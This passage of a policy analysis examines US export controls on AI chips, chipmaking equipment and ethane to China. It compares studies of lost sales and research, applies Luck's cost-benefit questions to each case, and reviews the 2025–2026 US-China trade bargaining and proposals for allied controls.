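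Most of the lost sales in the full scenario would go to companies outside China. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, mainly from memory chips, and Chinese firms about $9 billion. After five years the American share of the world chip market would be 38 percent instead of 48.

ITIF assumes in its model that lost sales reduce research, so the model cannot test whether they do. ITIF also assumes that American firms find no other buyers. But if South Korean and European firms sent more of their chips to China, they might have fewer for customers elsewhere, and American firms could fill some of those orders. The model keeps research at a fixed share of revenue. ITIF calls this conservative, saying that companies usually spend a smaller share on research when revenue falls, which would make the research losses larger than the model shows.

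### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Controls | Period | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Listings of particular Chinese customers | 2007–2022 for company accounts | Similar American exporters to China |
| CSIS (Schumacher) | Huawei listing of 2019; October 2022 rule | Two years before and after each | Chip firms that the controls did not affect |
| CSIS (Allen) | Successive equipment controls | 2016–2024 | The same companies' sales outside China |
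| Bonnet and colleagues | Restrictions on products for all of China, 2020–2023 | 2017–August 2024 | Other destinations and unrestricted products |
| ITIF | Hypothetical loss of some or all Chinese sales | From a 2024 baseline | Continued sales in China |

The findings of Crosignani and colleagues and those of Schumacher seem furthest apart, but the two studies cover different companies and periods. The New York Fed sample used by Crosignani and colleagues covers many kinds of electronics and machinery suppliers, and its company accounts end in 2022, before most of the AI boom. Schumacher's affected firms include companies whose sales soared in that boom. Both results could also be true of the same firm, which might lose revenue and cut jobs but still protect its research budget.

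Allen's figures show what American equipment makers sold, not what they would have sold without controls. They are evidence against the claim that Chinese firms had already displaced the Americans by 2023, but they do not rule out a smaller loss of sales. Bonnet and colleagues can estimate such a loss for exports from the United States, but not for American companies' total sales.

None of these studies compares research spending at firms that lost Chinese sales with spending at firms that gained equally from the AI boom but kept their Chinese customers. Without that comparison, the link between revenue and research remains unproven for the chip industry. Bonnet and colleagues do cite research finding that American suppliers of restricted products became less innovative, which gives the critics some support.

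The argument is more plausible for equipment makers than for Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers can buy some European and Japanese machines instead of American ones, and they may buy less from everyone while they use up their stockpiles. Nvidia has less to lose as long as buyers elsewhere want all the chips it can supply.

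## When does Luck think the security gain justifies the cost?

Luck accepts that the controls can be justified even if they are proven to cut research at American equipment makers, because a government may decide that keeping advanced chips from a rival's military is worth the loss. In their CSIS survey report, Koren and Luck write that the policy challenge is "not whether export controls are necessary" but whether the licensing process works. In the CSIS commentary of April 2026, Luck and his three co-authors call targeted controls essential for protecting military advantages, and give the example of stopping Iran from buying the foreign technology it needs to rebuild its weapons production.

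Neither publication explains how large a security gain must be to outweigh lost sales. Luck comes closest in his June 2025 CSIS commentary on ethane, which he wrote alone. His objections there amount to five questions about any control: whether the target country depends on the item, whether it can switch to something else, whether the control will cost that country more than it costs American firms, whether allies will join in, and whether officials studied all this before acting. Luck does not present these as a formal test or apply them to chips in the commentary.

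### Why the ethane controls fail

On June 3, 2025, BIS gave notice that it intended to deny licenses for three ethane cargoes that the energy company Enterprise Products Partners planned to ship to China. Luck's sources told him officials had looked only at total trade, seen that China took nearly half of US ethane exports, and concluded that they had leverage. But that share measures American sellers' dependence on China rather than the reverse.

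Ethane made up only 8 to 10 percent of the raw material for Chinese ethylene, compared with 70 percent for naphtha. Luck estimates that losing all American ethane would have cut China's ethylene capacity by at most 5 to 6 percent in the short term, until plants switched to naphtha at a higher cost.

American producers had fewer options. Ethane comes out of the ground with natural gas, so a producer that cannot sell it has to store it, burn it off, leave it in the gas or produce less gas. Luck puts the lost exports at roughly $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. He also writes that companies had to halt "billions of dollars" in planned exports, but at that rate the losses would take years to reach billions. He gives no dollar figure for China's extra naphtha costs, so his conclusion that American firms lost more rests, reasonably, on how easily Chinese plants could switch.

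The controls do no better on the other questions. Washington acted alone, and Luck warns that buyers in Japan, South Korea and Europe may now hesitate to rely on American natural gas, though he names none that have. He says no serious review took place, and that the Department of Energy could have told Commerce it was a bad idea. He wants officials to work out how the target would respond before they impose a control, and to withdraw the control quickly if it fails. He also points out that BIS spends far more on enforcement than on analysts who could do this work.

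### The same questions for chips and equipment

Ethane is an easy case because it has almost no military use and officials restricted it to put pressure on Beijing. Such pressure works only if the target suffers more than the country applying it. Which side loses more matters less for chips, because a control that keeps military technology away from China can be worthwhile even if American firms lose more money than Chinese firms do. The analysis below applies Luck's questions to other people's evidence, so the answers are not his findings.

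China depends on American AI chips far more than it did on American ethane. In November 2025 the best Chinese AI chip had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee (McGuire, 2025). McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, expects the figure to fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. Chinese laboratories can link many weaker chips together, but China also makes far fewer chips.

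In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the think tank IAPS estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 advanced chips to China. It concludes that this many chips would seriously boost Chinese AI development, and that nobody could reliably keep them from military users.

Yet Beijing has been willing to accept worse chips. In September 2025, a month after Washington cleared the H20, the Chinese government decided to ban its firms from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). ITIF takes this as evidence that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. But the decision also suggests that looser controls would not have won those customers back, at least for a chip as limited as the H20.

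Nvidia has found plenty of buyers elsewhere, whereas American ethane had no other market. According to CSIS, some analysts even worry that allowing H200 sales to China would hurt American customers, because making those chips would use factory capacity that could produce comparable or better ones for them.

Good substitutes for chipmaking equipment are even scarcer. McGuire estimates that ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and three American companies together hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market. He says a factory using only Chinese machines could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips, which were first sold in 2004. Charles Wessner of CSIS is less confident that the gap will last. He told S&P Global in April 2026 that Chinese firms "have made substantial progress" in equipment and materials. The two views are compatible, since an industry can advance quickly and still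 be many years behind.

The equipment controls are weakest on allied support. Unlike American companies, Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines in China's advanced factories and sell those factories less advanced equipment. McGuire cites a congressional investigation of Chinese customers that American firms could not supply. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from those customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. This is more direct evidence of backfill than national trade figures, because it covers specific sellers and buyers.

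American toolmakers initially warned of a "death spiral," according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2025). That has not happened, but they still have a lot to lose. The three largest sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and McGuire says every major equipment maker now gets about 40 percent of its revenue there.

By Luck's standards, the case for controlling AI chips and advanced equipment is much stronger than the case for controlling ethane. The equipment controls would meet those standards more clearly if the Dutch and Japanese governments closed the gaps.

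### What Washington and Beijing traded in 2025

Luck and his co-authors object most strongly to controls that the government imposes or lifts as part of a trade deal. In the CSIS commentary, they write that Washington used to change a control only when an adversary's behavior, the technology or the threat changed. In spring 2025, it restricted exports of ethane and chip design software to make China release rare earths, then lifted those restrictions in the June truce. Washington also promised, at least implicitly, to hold back further controls on China.

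The next round began on September 30, when BIS published its affiliates rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that any company at least 50 percent owned by firms on the Entity List would automatically face the same restrictions. Without the rule, a listed company can keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not yet named. About two weeks later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which would also have covered goods made in other countries with Chinese material. The co-authors compare these controls to the American foreign direct product rule. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new rules for a year.

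Both governments have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027. BIS moved the end of its suspension from November 9, 2026, to that date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its own pause while it negotiated a lasting trade deal with Washington, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The matching dates are strong evidence that the affiliates rule has become part of the trade talks.

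The co-authors argue that trading away export controls for concessions makes later controls harder to enforce. An ally that copies an American control gives up sales in China. If Washington then drops the control in exchange for something it wants, the ally has lost those sales for nothing and will suspect that security was never the real reason. Next time it may refuse to join, and its companies will supply what American companies cannot. The argument is plausible, but they do not name an ally that has refused for this reason.

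The bargaining achieved something, since rare earth exports resumed. Nobody outside the talks can say which American concession mattered most, but Luck's figures suggest that ethane mattered least and that the chip design software and the H20 were harder for China to replace.

Washington can also still tighten controls during the truce. The co-authors wrote in April 2026 that all actions affecting China had effectively stopped, but in November BIS restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

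### Controls by smaller groups of allies

Luck and his co-authors want plurilateral controls, which a small group of supplier countries agree on and apply together. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any proposal. It takes an average of three years to produce a new or revised control. In 2024 the United States and its allies began coordinating controls in a group they called "Wassenaar Minus One." The CSIS commentary proposes going further, with different groups of partners that can act quickly when they need to.

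The co-authors also want Washington to stop using controls for leverage and to base them on "rigorous economic analysis of the costs and benefits." BIS publishes little such analysis. When it suspended the affiliates rule, it estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications over the year, but it gave no figure for sales or for the effect on security. It did not analyze the effect on small businesses, saying the law did not require it to.

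*Emily Weinstein’s Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, given after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, makes similar proposals. It calls for a new multilateral control regime, a task force on supply chain chokepoints and a permanent body to monitor foreign technology. The task force could answer Luck's questions about dependence and substitutes before officials act.

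Luck and his co-authors also want Washington and Beijing to negotiate limits on their controls, including how each side lists and delists companies and how far its rules reach into other countries. They consider this urgent because China now uses controls against American allies. After Beijing restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, Chinese shipments of the controlled products fell 43 percent in two months, and rare earth shipments fell 78 percent. Japan processes some of these materials for American manufacturers.

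Cold War experience suggests that smaller groups will not solve every problem. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, had better conditions for cooperation than exist today, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). Even so, its list of controlled goods grew, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies. A short list, which the co-authors also want, would help with enforcement. Leaving Russia out would remove its veto, but Dutch and Japanese companies would still profit from sales that American companies cannot make.

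### The case for accepting lost sales

Some of the best replies to the cost argument come from Luck's own institution. In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman answer Marco Macchiavelli, not Luck. Girishankar is president of the CSIS department that includes Luck's program, and Borman is a non-resident expert there. Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study of suppliers, calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" for a country that wants to keep its leverage over China.

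Girishankar and Borman accept that controls cost American companies sales and profits, but they argue that a company's position relative to its rivals matters more. If an American toolmaker sells advanced machines to a Chinese chipmaker, it earns money now, but the buyer reaches the frontier sooner, develops its own substitutes and later competes with American products around the world. They think this would do far more damage than losing the sale. On this view, a study that counts only lost revenue leaves out what the company gains from a weaker competitor.

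Gregory Allen has applied this reasoning to Nvidia. He argued in August 2025 that Huawei would be a "much more significant threat" to the company without the Entity List and other controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025). That is hard to prove, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have developed with full access to foreign suppliers. It is similarly hard to prove that Chinese customers would have stayed with American firms without the controls.

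Girishankar and Borman also accept that controls encourage design-out, but reply that China was already seeking self-sufficiency. Its industrial plan Made in China 2025 predates the current controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* adds that Beijing restricts foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese firms become more capable. If so, American firms would have lost some of these customers anyway.

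Luck and his co-authors do not deny that China's drive began before the controls, but they say the controls strengthened it by winning over Chinese companies and officials who had been less committed. The research firm Rhodium Group agrees, writing in *Back to the Future* that the shift in American policy in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's effort. But the extra effort may not speed up China's progress, because the controls also deprive Chinese firms of the tools and parts they need.

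McGuire offers the most specific evidence that China's progress has slowed. He calls equipment controls "the single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied machines. China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and is now three behind. It still cannot make chips more advanced than 7 nanometers in large numbers. The controls probably explain much of this, since Washington persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to block exports to China of the ASML machines that leading factories use to make newer generations of chips. But McGuire also reports that China bought 90 of ASML's next-best machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those purchases could let it make many more 7-nanometer chips.

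McGuire would go much further than Luck. He wants to stop sales to China of every tool that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size that all advanced factories use. Many factories that make older chips also use it, and McGuire wants to slow those too. He does not estimate what the ban would cost American toolmakers, although it would affect much of their $20 billion in sales to China in 2024. Luck's approach would require that estimate before the government acted.

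All of them want allied governments to take part, but they disagree about how to achieve this. Luck and his co-authors prefer coalitions of willing partners. McGuire would apply the foreign direct product rule to allied companies until their governments match American controls, as Washington did when it built the coalition against Russia in 2022. Congress may soon settle part of this disagreement. McGuire wrote on December 5, 2026, that it was likely to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban exports to China of the ASML machines it has been stockpiling.

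Bargaining causes less disagreement. Girishankar and Borman write that using export controls as bargaining chips weakens the controls. They criticize both the easing of chip restrictions in return for rare earths and the reported granting of licenses for a share of export revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes another such trade since then, in which the administration offered permission for H200 sales. McGuire supports the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that a president could not trade it away.

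Girishankar and Borman also want the government to measure the effects of controls in near real time, which is close to what Luck asks for. They add that the time gained is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate. Wessner likewise argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment at home.

The remaining dispute is largely about a factual question, whether the controls hold Chinese firms back more than they spur them on. Each side can cite McGuire's figures for equipment, which show that Chinese toolmakers still held little of their home market in 2023 but had more than doubled their share since 2020.
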